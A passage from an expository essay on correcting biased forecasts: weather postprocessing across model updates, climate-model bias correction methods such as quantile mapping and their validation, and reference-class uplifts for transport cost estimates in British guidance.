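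The most thorough remedy is to rerun the new model over past dates. The service starts it from the archived conditions of, say, a morning in 2010 and compares its forecast with the observations that followed. These "reforecasts" supply years of errors from the new version before it makes any live forecasts. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the ideal solution, but one that takes a great deal of computing time that could otherwise go towards a more detailed model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the American weather service nonetheless produce hundreds of reforecasts every week. Reforecasts are especially useful for rare events, which a short record may not contain.

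Without reforecasts, a service must choose how much of its old archive to use. A short sliding window, typically the last 30 to 60 days, soon contains only errors from the new version, but it gives noisy estimates. A long archive gives steadier estimates that may be out of date. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared a 40-day window with several alternatives, including one that added the 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years, for a maximum of 364 days. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the estimated bias has a variance of 0.225 (9/40) with the short window and 0.025 (9/364) with the long one. If all the earlier years came from an old version with a different bias, the long archive would do worse only if the two biases differed by more than about 0.5 °C. In practice, errors on neighbouring days are correlated,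 which adds noise to both estimates and raises that threshold.

Lang and colleagues tested this trade-off on ECMWF temperature forecasts for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They chose a model change in March 2016 that was likely to disturb the corrections, because a finer grid changed the model's terrain heights. The two methods that used several years of data outperformed the 40-day window by a median of about 3–5%. In the plains and foothills, they kept most of this advantage even when their training data came mainly or entirely from the old version. At mountain stations, where the new terrain mattered most, the advantage disappeared in the two years after the change and returned once the training data included both versions. The study covers only one model change and one weather variable, and a larger change could favour the short window.

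Short windows nevertheless remain common. Keller and colleagues used a 45-day window partly because the models changed so often, and *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, published in 2026, describes rolling windows as among the most widely used methods. Rolling windows are simple to run and need no record of which model version produced each forecast.

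### Three updates to a German model

The German weather service made larger changes to its model for wind gusts. In March 2017 it changed how it set the starting conditions, in May 2018 it refined the grid, and in February 2021 it replaced the model. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, followed eight correction methods trained on forecasts from 2010 to 2015, without retraining them, until June 2023. At each date a statistical test ruled out any method whose average accuracy since 2016 was clearly worse than another's.

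In the average over 166 stations, the test ruled out the raw forecasts first and permanently, while two corrections based on neural networks were never ruled out. Over the whole period, the best of the old corrections were therefore still better than none. But a running average over seven years can hide a poor final year, so the result does not prove that they still helped after the model was replaced in 2021. Results at individual stations were less stable. At 55 of them, some methods that the test had ruled out became competitive again towards the end of the period, and at another 55, at least one method repeatedly dropped out and came back. The updates had changed which correction worked best, even where correcting the forecasts still helped.

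Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, examined what to do when retraining is possible. They gave each neural network an indicator for every major update, a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on the date of the update. With these indicators, networks trained on longer periods did slightly better than networks trained only on recent data, even when the longer period included forecasts from a model the service had since replaced. ModelMIX also had an indicator for the 2021 change, and its developers counted each forecast from the new model twice.

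In preliminary tests of a simple ensemble MOS, by contrast, using only data since the last update worked better than using a longer record with version indicators. This is probably because an indicator in a small equation can shift the forecast but cannot change how the equation uses its other predictors, whereas a network can learn a different correction for each version. Whether long archives are better, as Lang and colleagues suggest, therefore depends on the correction method as well as the size of the change.

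Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, try to adjust the old correction without any forecasts from the new version. Their form of MOS sets the slope β to the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the forecasts, and sets the intercept α so that the corrected forecasts have the same mean as the observations. Suppose observed temperatures at a station have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the old model's forecasts have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Then β is 0.8 and α is 4. If the new version's forecasts have a mean of 11 °C and a standard deviation of 4.5 °C, β should be 0.89 and α should be 2.2. Keeping the old values would make the corrected forecasts 0.8 °C too warm on average.

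The new mean and standard deviation are hard to know in advance. Demaeyer and Vannitsem treat the update as a small extra term in the model's equations. They use a linear approximation of the old model to calculate how that term would have shifted each past forecast, then average the shifts to estimate the new mean and standard deviation. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, they changed the friction and the temperature contrast between regions, and the adjusted corrections worked for forecasts up to four days ahead, which was as far ahead as the correction was useful at all. The method requires a modest change that can be written into the equations, so it would not suit replacing one model with another.

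### Machine-learned weather models

Some newer weather models learn from decades of past weather data instead of solving physical equations. ECMWF runs one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model. According to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), both often have systematic errors that call for statistical correction. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applied an existing open-source correction system, IMPROVER, to AIFS forecasts.

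A correction can become outdated when the weather model is updated. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limits on the model's output removed much of a bias in its precipitation forecasts. A correction trained on the previous version would therefore overcorrect the new version's forecasts.

Developers have begun to build such corrections into the models. HRRRCast, described in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), is trained on data from several versions of an American regional model. Its developers label the data by version, much as Primo and colleagues did, and gradually reduce the weight of the older versions during training without discarding them. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), AI agents edited the parameters of seven published weather models to try to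 reduce their errors ten days ahead. One type of edit applied the simplest bias correction inside the model, shifting its output by an amount calculated from its average past errors.

Machine-learned models need much less computing power to run reforecasts. But reforecasts for the years in a model's training data would make its errors look too small, because the developers fitted the model to that weather. Only dates outside the training data give a fair record of errors to learn from.

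### Why weather suits these methods

A station with one forecast a day provides 365 errors a year, all for the same quantity, place and lead time. Primo and colleagues trained some of their networks on about 564,000 pairs of forecasts and observations each, from nine years of data. Nearby stations share the same weather, so far fewer of the errors are independent, but there are still enough to fit separate corrections for different seasons and lead times. By contrast, the tournament that began in 2022 had 38 known outcomes after three years, on subjects as different as mathematics tests and the price of hydrogen.

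Fast outcomes also limit the damage from a correction that has stopped working, because a service can see within weeks that its corrected forecasts are worse than the raw ones. When a new version of the model makes the record of old errors obsolete, the service can run that version on past weather conditions, without any information about what happened next, and measure its errors. A person cannot repeat a forecast from 2022 without knowing what AI systems achieved in 2023, so a panel that changes its members or methods has to wait for new outcomes.

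## Does a correction still hold when the world it was learned in has changed?

Weather services correct their forecasts using recent errors, which were made in much the same climate. Climate scientists apply corrections learned from the past few decades to a warmer world that may be 50 or 100 years away, so nobody can check the corrected projections before they are needed.

Climate modellers also cannot fit a regression like model output statistics, which pairs each forecast with the weather that followed. A climate model generates its own sequence of storms and heatwaves, so its weather for 3 July 1995 does not correspond to the real weather that day. Modellers can compare only long-run statistics, such as the average July temperature or the share of very hot days, with observations.

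### Three ways to correct a climate model

The delta-change method adds the model's projected change to the observed record. Suppose a model's average summer temperature rises from 21 °C in the past to 23 °C in the future, while the observed past average was 20 °C. The method adds 2 °C to every observed day, for a future average of 22 °C. Mean correction starts from the model's future days and subtracts 1 °C, because the model was that much too warm in the past, which also gives 22 °C. The two averages always agree, but delta change keeps the observed mix of hot and cool days, while mean correction keeps the model's mix. For rainfall, both methods usually use ratios instead of differences.

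Quantile mapping corrects the whole distribution. As Cannon, Sobie and Murdock (2015), in *Bias Correction of GCM Precipitation by Quantile Mapping*, define it, the corrected value is

x̂ = Fₒ⁻¹(Fₘ(x)),

where Fₘ(x) is the share of the model's past days with a value of x or less, and Fₒ⁻¹ finds the observed value with the same share of past days at or below it. If 90% of the model's past days were at or below 27 °C and 90% of observed days were at or below 29 °C, the method changes 27 °C to 29 °C.

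The example below uses the temperatures of five summer days, ranked, in °C. The model is 1 °C too warm on average, and its temperatures vary too little. It projects that every day will warm by 2 °C.

| Day | Model, past | Observed, past | Model, future | Mean correction | Quantile mapping | Quantile delta mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 13 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Second | 17 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
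| Middle | 21 | 20 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Fourth | 25 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Hottest | 29 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| Average | 21 | 20 | 23 | 22 | 22.8 | 22 |

Quantile mapping here interpolates between past pairs of modelled and observed temperatures. A future modelled day of 27 °C lies halfway between the past modelled values of 25 °C and 29 °C, so it is corrected to 29 °C, halfway between the observed values of 26 °C and 32 °C. Interpolation cannot correct the future day of 31 °C, because it is hotter than any past day in the model. For that day, the table follows a common convention and applies the correction from the hottest past day, +3 °C.

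### How quantile mapping changes the projected trend

Quantile mapping has turned a climate model's projected warming of 2 °C into 2.8 °C. It stretches every 4 °C difference between the model's days to 6 °C to match the observed spread in temperature, and this also stretches the warming. If the model's days varied too much, the correction would reduce the warming.

Quantile mapping can substantially alter the changes that climate models project. Cannon and colleagues constructed an example in which a model with the right average rainfall but 30% too little variability projected a 40% increase. Quantile mapping raised that increase to 58.6%. They then applied it to three global models' rainfall projections for Canada up to the 2080s. The uncorrected models projected increases of at most 120% in the heaviest daily rainfall expected once in 20 years, but quantile mapping raised the increase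 above 500% in some places. Pierce, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2015) found that, across 21 global models, quantile mapping and a related method could change the projected monthly mean by up to 2 °C for temperature and 30 percentage points for rainfall.

Trend-preserving methods separate the model's change from its bias. Quantile delta mapping, which Cannon and colleagues used, finds a future day's rank among the model's future days, then adds the model's change at that rank to the observed past value at the same rank. In the table, the model's hottest future day is 2 °C warmer than its hottest past day, so the corrected value is the observed 32 °C plus 2 °C, or 34 °C. Delta change would give the same five values here, but only because the model warms every day by the same amount.

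For rainfall, the change is a ratio. In an example from Cannon and colleagues, a simulated day with 36.5 mm of rain in 2065 is at the 99th percentile. That percentile was 28.5 mm in the model's simulation of the past and 22.6 mm in the observations, so the corrected value is 22.6 × (36.5/28.5), or 28.9 mm. With this method, the largest increase in Canada's once-in-20-years rainfall was about 140%, much closer to the maximum in the uncorrected models.

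Preserving the trend helps only if the trend is right. In *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes without adverse effect*, Maurer and Pierce (2014) found that quantile mapping altered the rainfall changes simulated by individual models but did not make the average over many models worse.

### What each correction assumes

Mean correction assumes that the average signed error, observation minus model, will be the same in the future as in the past:

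Oᶠ − Mᶠ = Oᵖ − Mᵖ,

where O and M are the true and simulated long-run averages, and the superscripts stand for future and past. Rearranged, this becomes Oᶠ − Oᵖ = Mᶠ − Mᵖ, which means that the real climate changes by exactly as much as the model does. A constant bias and a correct projection of warming are therefore the same assumption. If a model warms too quickly, mean correction can fix its starting point but not its trend.

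Quantile mapping assumes that a given simulated value always needs the same correction, while quantile delta mapping assumes that a given rank does. For example, quantile mapping leaves the future day of 23 °C in the table unchanged, because past days of 23 °C would have needed no correction. Quantile delta mapping subtracts 1 °C from it, because it is the middle day and the model's middle day used to be 1 °C too warm.

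Past data alone cannot show which assumption will hold. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues point out in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* (2017) that a 25 °C day may be a rare sunny day in today's climate but an overcast, rainy one in a warmer climate. A correction learned from sunny days might then be wrong, even though 25 °C is well within the range of past temperatures. For temperatures above that range, there are no errors to learn from, so the analyst has to choose how to extend the correction.

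Maraun (2012) shows in *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature* that subtracting the old bias helps as long as more than half of it remains, ignoring sampling noise. For example, if a model is 2 °C too cold today, adding 2 °C improves its projection as long as the model will still be more than 1 °C too cold in the future.

Maraun distinguishes three reasons a climate model's bias may seem to change. The bias really does change if the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases. The change is only apparent if a few decades of data give a poor estimate of the bias, or if the bias differs between types of weather that become more or less common.

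### Using one model as another's future

In a pseudo-reality experiment, researchers treat one climate model's simulation as the real world. They correct a second model using only the first model's simulated past, then compare the corrected projections with the first model's simulated future.

Maraun tested this with four 25 km regional models of Europe, all driven by the same global model. Corrections derived from 1970–1999 were tested on 2070–2099 for every pair of models. On average, correction greatly reduced the errors in both temperature and rainfall. But it barely improved summer temperatures in central Europe, and in some areas it increased the errors. Winter temperature errors increased most over the Barents Sea, the White Sea and the Gulf of Bothnia.

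The failures had plausible physical causes. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, and the models differed in how much this reflection declined as the climate warmed. In summer, they also differed in how cloud cover and soil moisture changed. In dry parts of the Mediterranean, summer rain is so rare that even 30 years of data gave a noisy estimate of the bias.

Slow natural cycles can cause similar errors in a correction. Bonnet and colleagues (2022) used many simulations from a single climate model and treated some as observations. Corrected temperature projections for Europe were more accurate when the simulation being corrected and the one treated as observations were in a similar phase of a decades-long cycle in North Atlantic temperatures. Otherwise, the correction adjusted for part of the cycle as if it were bias.

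Such experiments probably make correction look safer than it is. Maraun's four models shared a global model, so the test left out any change in that global model's bias. And if all the models make the same mistake in their response to warming, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Training on cold years and testing on warm ones

The alternative is to use real observations and make the training and test periods as different as possible, a design called a differential split-sample test. Teutschbein and Seibert (2013), in *Is bias correction of regional climate model (RCM) simulations possible*, did this for five Swedish river catchments, using 15 regional models and data from 1961 to 2000. They sorted the 40 years by observed temperature, trained the corrections on the 20 coldest and tested them on the 20 warmest, and vice versa. They then did the same with dry and wet years.

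The two groups of years differed by 0.9–1.7 °C in temperature, or by 6–30% in rainfall, which is comparable to the changes climate models project for Sweden later this century. The regional models took their large-scale weather from a reconstruction of past weather, so the simulated years could be matched with real ones. The table gives the average error in seasonal temperature (°C) over the five catchments after training on cold years and testing on warm ones.

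| Season | Uncorrected | Delta change | Mean correction | Quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| Spring | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Summer | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Autumn | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

All three methods reduced temperature errors in spring, summer and autumn. In winter, the average obscures differences between catchments. Mean correction reduced the error from 3.7 to 1.5 °C at one northern catchment but increased it at the other four, including from 0.3 to 1.5 °C at Vattholmaån, north of Stockholm. Quantile mapping increased the error there less, to 0.8 °C. For autumn rainfall, the uncorrected models were already fairly accurate, and every method made the results worse at at least four of the five catchments.

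Teutschbein and Seibert recommend quantile mapping, which also corrected the spread and the extremes, and question the use of the two simpler methods for future climates. Quantile mapping may have succeeded here because of the same stretching that distorts trends. The models underestimated the difference between cold and warm years, so enlarging it could bring them closer to the observations. That underestimate does not show that models also underestimate the warming caused by greenhouse gases.

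The test is also harder than the temperature gap alone would make it. Some years fell into the cold group partly because of chance variations that the models did not reproduce. The models therefore looked too warm in those years, and a correction learned from those years would make predictions for the warm years too cold, even if the underlying bias had not changed.

### Whether correction is justified at all

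Ehret, Zehe and colleagues (2012), in *Should we apply bias correction to global and regional climate model data?*, argue that correction "hides rather than reduces uncertainty". Corrected simulations are adjusted to match past observations, so users may trust the projections more than the model justifies. Climate models are credible largely because they obey physical laws, such as the conservation of energy and water, but correcting temperature and rainfall separately, one place at a time, can break the physical relationships between the two.

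Ehret and colleagues also ask why hydrologists correct the rainfall that goes into a river model instead of the river flow that comes out. The statistical justification is the same for both, but they doubt that hydrologists would accept a corrected flow without knowing how much the correction had changed it. They propose publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side. In the long term, they would rather reduce the bias itself, with higher-resolution models and large ensembles.

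Practitioners reply that the uncorrected output is often unusable. Ehret and colleagues themselves cite a regional model that simulated almost twice the observed rainfall over Europe. Teutschbein and Seibert think correction is often unavoidable in studies of local impacts, because errors of this size would carry over into every later calculation. The meteorologist Stéphane Vannitsem, who reviewed Ehret and colleagues' article, argued that the purpose of correction is to give the best possible forecast or simulation, and that this is valuable in itself (*Author's response to reviewers and guest comments*, 2012). This defence is strongest where someone can test whether the corrected forecast is better. But in his own experiments with simplified models, Vannitsem had found that corrections do not transfer straightforwardly from one climate to another.

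Maraun and colleagues take a middle position, accepting correction only when the model represents the relevant physical processes reasonably well. They show that a standard statistical check, which compares only long-run distributions in years kept out of the training data, cannot establish this. They used quantile mapping to adjust daily temperatures over the Southern Ocean to match the distribution of daily rainfall in central Europe. This correction was meaningless, but its result still looked reasonable in the withheld years because long-run distributions change slowly.

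Maraun and colleagues also describe a global model that places the peak of western Europe's winter rainfall about 20° of latitude too far south. The model projects that the Atlantic storm track will move north, which brings more rain to the northern side of its misplaced track. But that area is still south of the real track. Correcting the rainfall at each location therefore makes the peak appear to move south, the opposite of what the model projected. Adjusting local averages cannot repair this, and they recommend excluding such models before correcting the rest.

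Preserving the trend does not always help either. In California's mountains, melting snow exposes darker ground, which speeds up warming at high altitudes, but a coarse global model misses this effect. A trend-preserving correction keeps the model's unrealistically even warming, while quantile mapping changes it in ways unrelated to snow. Maraun and colleagues suggest basing the correction on the process that causes the error, such as soil moisture in summer, or learning the missing pattern of warming from more detailed models.

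### Letting the correction weaken with time

Standard corrections apply in full however far ahead the projection looks. Immorlano, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations*, tested whether observations should count for less as the climate moves away from the past. They trained a machine-learning system on daily temperatures from 17 global climate models and on the observed record up to 2024. It can imitate any of the models or extrapolate the observed record, and it can blend the two:

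blend ∝ (climate model)^(1−γ) × (extrapolated observations)^γ.

Each term in brackets is a probability distribution, and γ is the weight on observations. For two bell curves of equal width, the centre of the blend is the weighted average of their centres. If the climate model's curve is centred on 24 °C and the extrapolated record's curve on 20 °C, the blend is centred on 20.2 °C when γ is 0.94 and on 20.9 °C when γ is 0.77.

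To choose the weight, Immorlano and colleagues treated each of the 17 models in turn as the real world and hid its future from the system. The best weight fell from 0.94 in 2025 to 0.84 in 2100 under moderate emissions, and to 0.77 under very high emissions. Observations therefore remained useful throughout the century, but became less useful as the climate moved further from the one in which they were made.

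With these weights, the median error in yearly global temperature fell from about 0.5 °C to between 0.24 and 0.38 °C, depending on emissions. For one model, MIROC6, quantile delta mapping and another established correction, both learned from the past and then left unchanged, reduced the error by only 8–16%, compared with 41–62% for the new method. This is partly because quantile delta mapping keeps each model's projected warming, and so cannot correct it.

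The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Immorlano and colleagues chose the weights using the same 17 models on which they measured the gains. The method's ranges were also too narrow. Ranges meant to contain MIROC6's temperature in 90% of years contained it in only 62–72%. The experiment also could not detect a bias that all 17 models share, because every test future came from a climate model.

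## How do planners correct cost estimates with reference-class uplifts?

Transport planners' forecasts also take years to check, but their errors come from people instead of computer models. Each project yields only one error, and a planning team may wait a decade to learn it, so teams rarely collect enough errors to measure their own bias. Planners therefore use other teams' errors, in a method called reference-class forecasting. They gather completed projects of the same kind, called a reference class, measure how far each one exceeded its estimate, and raise the new estimate by a percentage based on those overruns. This percentage is called an uplift.

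Reference-class forecasting grew out of 1970s work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, in guidance that the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg wrote with the consultancy COWI.

### From past overruns to an uplift

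Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, begins with the choice of class. It should be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough for its projects to resemble the new one, and ten projects are normally the minimum. The analyst then calculates the overrun of each project,

overrun = actual cost / estimated cost − 1,

with both costs in constant prices, so that general inflation does not count as an error. Ranking the overruns gives F(u), the share of past projects with an overrun of u or less. The sponsor of the new project decides what risk r of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and the uplift and budget follow:

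u = F⁻¹(1 − r)

budget = estimate × (1 + u).

Suppose planners expect a metro line to cost £300 million. In Flyvbjerg's class of 46 rail projects, half had an overrun of 40% or less, and 80% had an overrun of 57% or less. A sponsor who accepts an even chance of exceeding the budget adds 40% and sets aside £420 million. One who wants to be 80% sure of staying within budget adds 57% and sets aside £471 million. (The guidance prints £504 million for the second budget, but that is the figure for 90% certainty, which needs an uplift of 68%.)

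The lower level suits a ministry that pays for many projects and can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. Flyvbjerg recommends the 80% or 90% level for a stand-alone project with no other source of money.

The department later commissioned an update from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database now includes Flyvbjerg's. The table compares the 2004 uplifts with those in the update, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), for estimates made when a government decides to build.

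| Class | Projects, 2004 | 50% level | 80% level | Projects, 2020 | 50% level | 80% level | Mean overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% | 30% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% | 28% |

With the newer figures, the budget for the metro line is £357 million at the 50% level and £480 million at the 80% level. The rail uplift at the 50% level has halved, but this is poor evidence that planners have improved. The different mix of projects is a more likely reason, since the 2004 class covered only Europe and North America, while the 2020 class also includes 69 projects from Asia. Oxford Global Projects also removed contingency allowances from the original estimates, whereas Flyvbjerg did not know how many of the 2004 budgets contained them. This change cannot explain the fall,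 because removing an allowance lowers the estimate and so raises the measured overrun.

### Why the average differs from the 50% level

The 2004 guidance treats the average overrun and the 50% level, or median, as the same number. They are equal only if overruns are spread evenly around the median, and a few projects with very large overruns usually raise the average. The newer data on information technology (IT) projects are an extreme case, with a median overrun of 0% and an average of 42%.

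*Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), the government's review of the update, therefore recommends the mean for economic appraisal and for setting contingencies. If a ministry built ten railways estimated at £300 million each and added the median uplift of 19% to each estimate, it would have £3.57 billion, but the ten together would cost £3.9 billion on average.

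Even that may be too little, because Oxford Global Projects left out the lowest and highest 5% of overruns when calculating its means. It did this to stop extreme cases from dominating them. De Reyck and colleagues object that extreme overruns are part of the risk a new project faces, and suggest removing only those that look like data errors.

### Project stage and baseline

An uplift applies only to estimates made at the same stage as those in the reference class. Early estimates leave more of the design undecided, and the project may still grow. For rail, Oxford Global Projects gives these overruns at the three points where British projects need approval:

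| Stage | 50% level | 80% level | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline business case | 19% | 121% | 56% |
| Outline business case | 19% | 77% | 33% |
| Full business case (decision to build) | 19% | 60% | 30% |

At the first stage, 80% certainty for the £300 million metro would require £663 million. The median does not change between stages. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners stick too closely to their first number, so the typical project's estimate hardly improves before construction, while the projects with the largest changes in scope can be identified earlier.

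There is reason to doubt that pattern. De Reyck and colleagues would expect the median to change between the first two approvals, based on their earlier study of British rail projects. The differences between stages are also suspiciously regular. At the 80% level, the uplifts for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and trains are all 17 points higher at the middle stage than at the last, and 61 points higher at the first stage than at the last. The early-stage uplifts therefore appear to come from one common adjustment rather than separate records for each class.

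Flyvbjerg suggests reducing the uplift in line with spending after the decision to build. When 40% of the budget has been spent, 60% of the uplift remains, so a rail uplift of 57% becomes about 34%. This is a rule of thumb, because there were few data on how fast the risk falls. It is meant to stop planners from making their own optimistic reductions.

The right uplift depends as much on what the baseline estimate already includes as on the date. Many projects have a quantified risk assessment, in which engineers list what might go wrong and add the expected cost of each problem. Older British guidance applied a rail uplift of only 4% at the full business case, compared with a mean of 30% in the update. De Reyck and colleagues think the main reason is that the old uplift applied to estimates that already included the assessed risks. For example, if those risks added 25% to the metro's basic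 cost of £300 million, the estimate would be £375 million. A 4% uplift would then bring it to £390 million, the same as adding 30% to the basic cost. Adding 30% to £375 million would give £487.5 million and count many of the same risks twice.

### What British guidance requires

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow when proposing significant spending, requires planners to adjust explicitly for optimism at the start of an appraisal by raising the expected costs and duration and lowering the expected benefits. Each adjustment should reflect the average error in the organisation's own past forecasts, or in those of similar bodies. Organisations without such records can use generic percentages from the Treasury. As planners pay to prevent particular risks, they reduce the adjustment in proportion.

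The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) contains the detailed rules for transport. The planner identifies the project's type and stage, adds the recommended percentage to the basic capital cost, and tests how the result changes with other percentages. The recommended uplifts are the means from the 2020 update. At the three stages, they are 56%, 33% and 30% for rail and 46%, 23% and 20% for roads. Roads had enough British projects for a separate class. Promoters must justify a lower figure with evidence. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2026), which lists revisions prompted by the new Green Book, does not mention optimism bias.

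The purpose of the uplift has also narrowed since 2004, when Flyvbjerg used it to set budgets. The department now uses it to test whether a project would still be worth building if costs overran as they have in the past. The financial budget relies on the project's own risk assessment.

The department sets no standard reduction for benefits to match the cost uplifts, although benefit forecasts also have errors. It only asks planners to explore lower benefits in sensitivity tests. In the 2020 update, rail projects carried on average 25% fewer passengers than forecast. Suppose a railway is forecast to produce benefits worth twice its costs. If costs rise by 30% and benefits fall by 25%, the benefit-cost ratio drops from 2.0 to about 1.15. Correcting only the costs would leave the ratio at about 1.54.

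### Optimism or misstatement?

Researchers disagree about why estimates are too low. One explanation is honest optimism, in which planners believe their numbers because they imagine the project going to plan. The other is strategic misstatement, in which promoters choose a low number because it helps to win approval. The title of a 2002 article by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl puts the choice bluntly: *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?*

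The main argument for deliberate misstatement is that honest mistakes should shrink as planners gain experience and better techniques, yet Flyvbjerg reports that overruns had stayed high for 70 years. Incentives in Britain also favoured low estimates. Central government paid for major local schemes, and the officials and experts Flyvbjerg's team interviewed knew of no approved scheme that it had cancelled for going over budget. But an honest habit of mind can also last for 70 years. Most of the interviewees blamed intentional cheating less than a routine that had never demanded careful risk analysis.

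The uplift can work whether planners are optimistic or deliberately misstate costs, because it uses only the ratio of actual to estimated cost. If one planner forgets £120 million of likely costs and another hides them, both submit an estimate of £300 million for a £420 million railway, and an uplift of 40% corrects both. The correction assumes that the mix of causes stays much the same. Training may reduce optimism, while misstatement depends on who pays for overruns and who checks the estimate. Flyvbjerg recommends making local authorities pay part of any overrun, which could reduce misstatement and leave the old uplift too large. Promoters may also change their estimates in response to the uplift itself.

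### Has the method made forecasts more accurate?

The cleanest tests apply an uplift to completed projects outside the reference class. Oxford Global Projects summarises one by Bayram and Al-Jibouri (2016), who estimated the distribution of overruns from 315 building projects in Turkey and tested it on another 105. The uplifted estimates were more accurate than the contract sums, though the size of the gain depended on how they measured error. In a companion study, reference-class forecasting did best when it started from rough estimates made before the design. For estimates made after the design, simple regression and a type of neural network did better.

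Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference-class forecasting on 56 construction projects with two conventional methods, one that simulated a project's risks and one that extrapolated from its progress and spending so far. Reference-class forecasting had the lowest average percentage error for costs, and it did best when the class contained only projects from the same company. Walczak and Majchrzak (2018), however, studied 65 chemical projects at one company and concluded that the method suits only large, uniform groups of projects. Allahaim and colleagues (2015) found that, for infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a regression on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than a plain uplift.

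Some of the evidence in the update does not measure accuracy. Two studies of British offshore wind farms found that larger budgets and longer schedules, based on nine or ten earlier farms, would make projects more likely to finish on time and within budget, but any increase would do that. Doubling every estimate would bring almost all projects in under budget but make most of the estimates worse. A fair test has to penalise estimates that are too high as well as those that are too low.

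None of these studies shows how the British uplifts have performed since 2004. De Reyck and colleagues asked for a comparison of the uplifted forecasts with final costs, and for a test on projects left out of the reference class. Comparing the 2004 uplifts with the newer ones gives only a rough check. The 2004 rail uplift for 80% certainty was 57%, close to the 60% in the larger class. The 40% uplift for even odds would have covered the cost overruns of roughly two thirds of the projects in the larger class, rather than half, so it was too high. For British roads, the old uplift for 80% certainty was 32% and the new one is 37%, so the old one was slightly too low. This is not an independent test, because the new classes build on the old database and the baselines differ.

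In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), Tim Neerup Themsen followed the estimating process in a large Danish rail programme and concluded that reference-class forecasting had been inaccurate there. The case is a reason not to treat an uplifted estimate as precise. But one programme is not enough to tell whether the uplifts are right on average, since even a perfect uplift at the 50% level will be too low for half of all projects and too high for most of the others.

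### The dispute over overrun data

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the evidence behind the uplifts. They rejected the claim that planners' lies explain most overruns, and they criticised the baseline and the selection of projects in Flyvbjerg's research. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, which his critics consider too early because the design is still immature and later changes in scope look like errors in the estimate.

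The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured overrun. Suppose a government approves a railway at £300 million, signs contracts for £400 million after expanding the design, and finally pays £440 million. The overrun is 47% from the decision to build but only 10% from the contract. The 10% figure is fairer to the engineers who priced the final design, but the right baseline for an uplift is the estimate it will be added to. A minister deciding whether to build has only the £300 million estimate, and adding 10% to it would leave the budget £110 million short. De Reyck and colleagues similarly argue that budgets should allow for future changes in scope unless an expanded project must be approved again.

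Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied later that year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. They accused the critics of mixing inconsistent baselines themselves and of relying on unrepresentative samples and data with the outliers removed. They also argued that changes in scope and complexity are not the root cause of overruns, because a planner free of bias would have allowed for them.

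The critics have a stronger case on data selection. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance started with 353 projects for which cost data existed, rejected 85 because the data were poor, and kept the 252 in Europe and North America, so the sample is not random. Flyvbjerg argues that it probably understates overruns, since managers of bad projects have reason to withhold their figures and others may report whichever estimate makes them look best. That is plausible, but the sample could also overstate overruns if expensive failures attract more audits and research. The guidance contains no data that could show which is true.

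Other evidence also points to large overruns at early stages. De Reyck and colleagues' earlier study used records of mostly small repairs and improvements from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. At the earliest stage, costs exceeded the basic estimate by an average of 64%, compared with 56% in the 2020 update. The agreement suggests that early underestimates are not an artefact of Flyvbjerg's sample. It provides little evidence about the later stages, where the two studies used different baselines, or about whether optimism or deceit caused the underestimates. De Reyck and colleagues could not replicate the update's analysis because its data are confidential.

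### How large and how similar should the class be?

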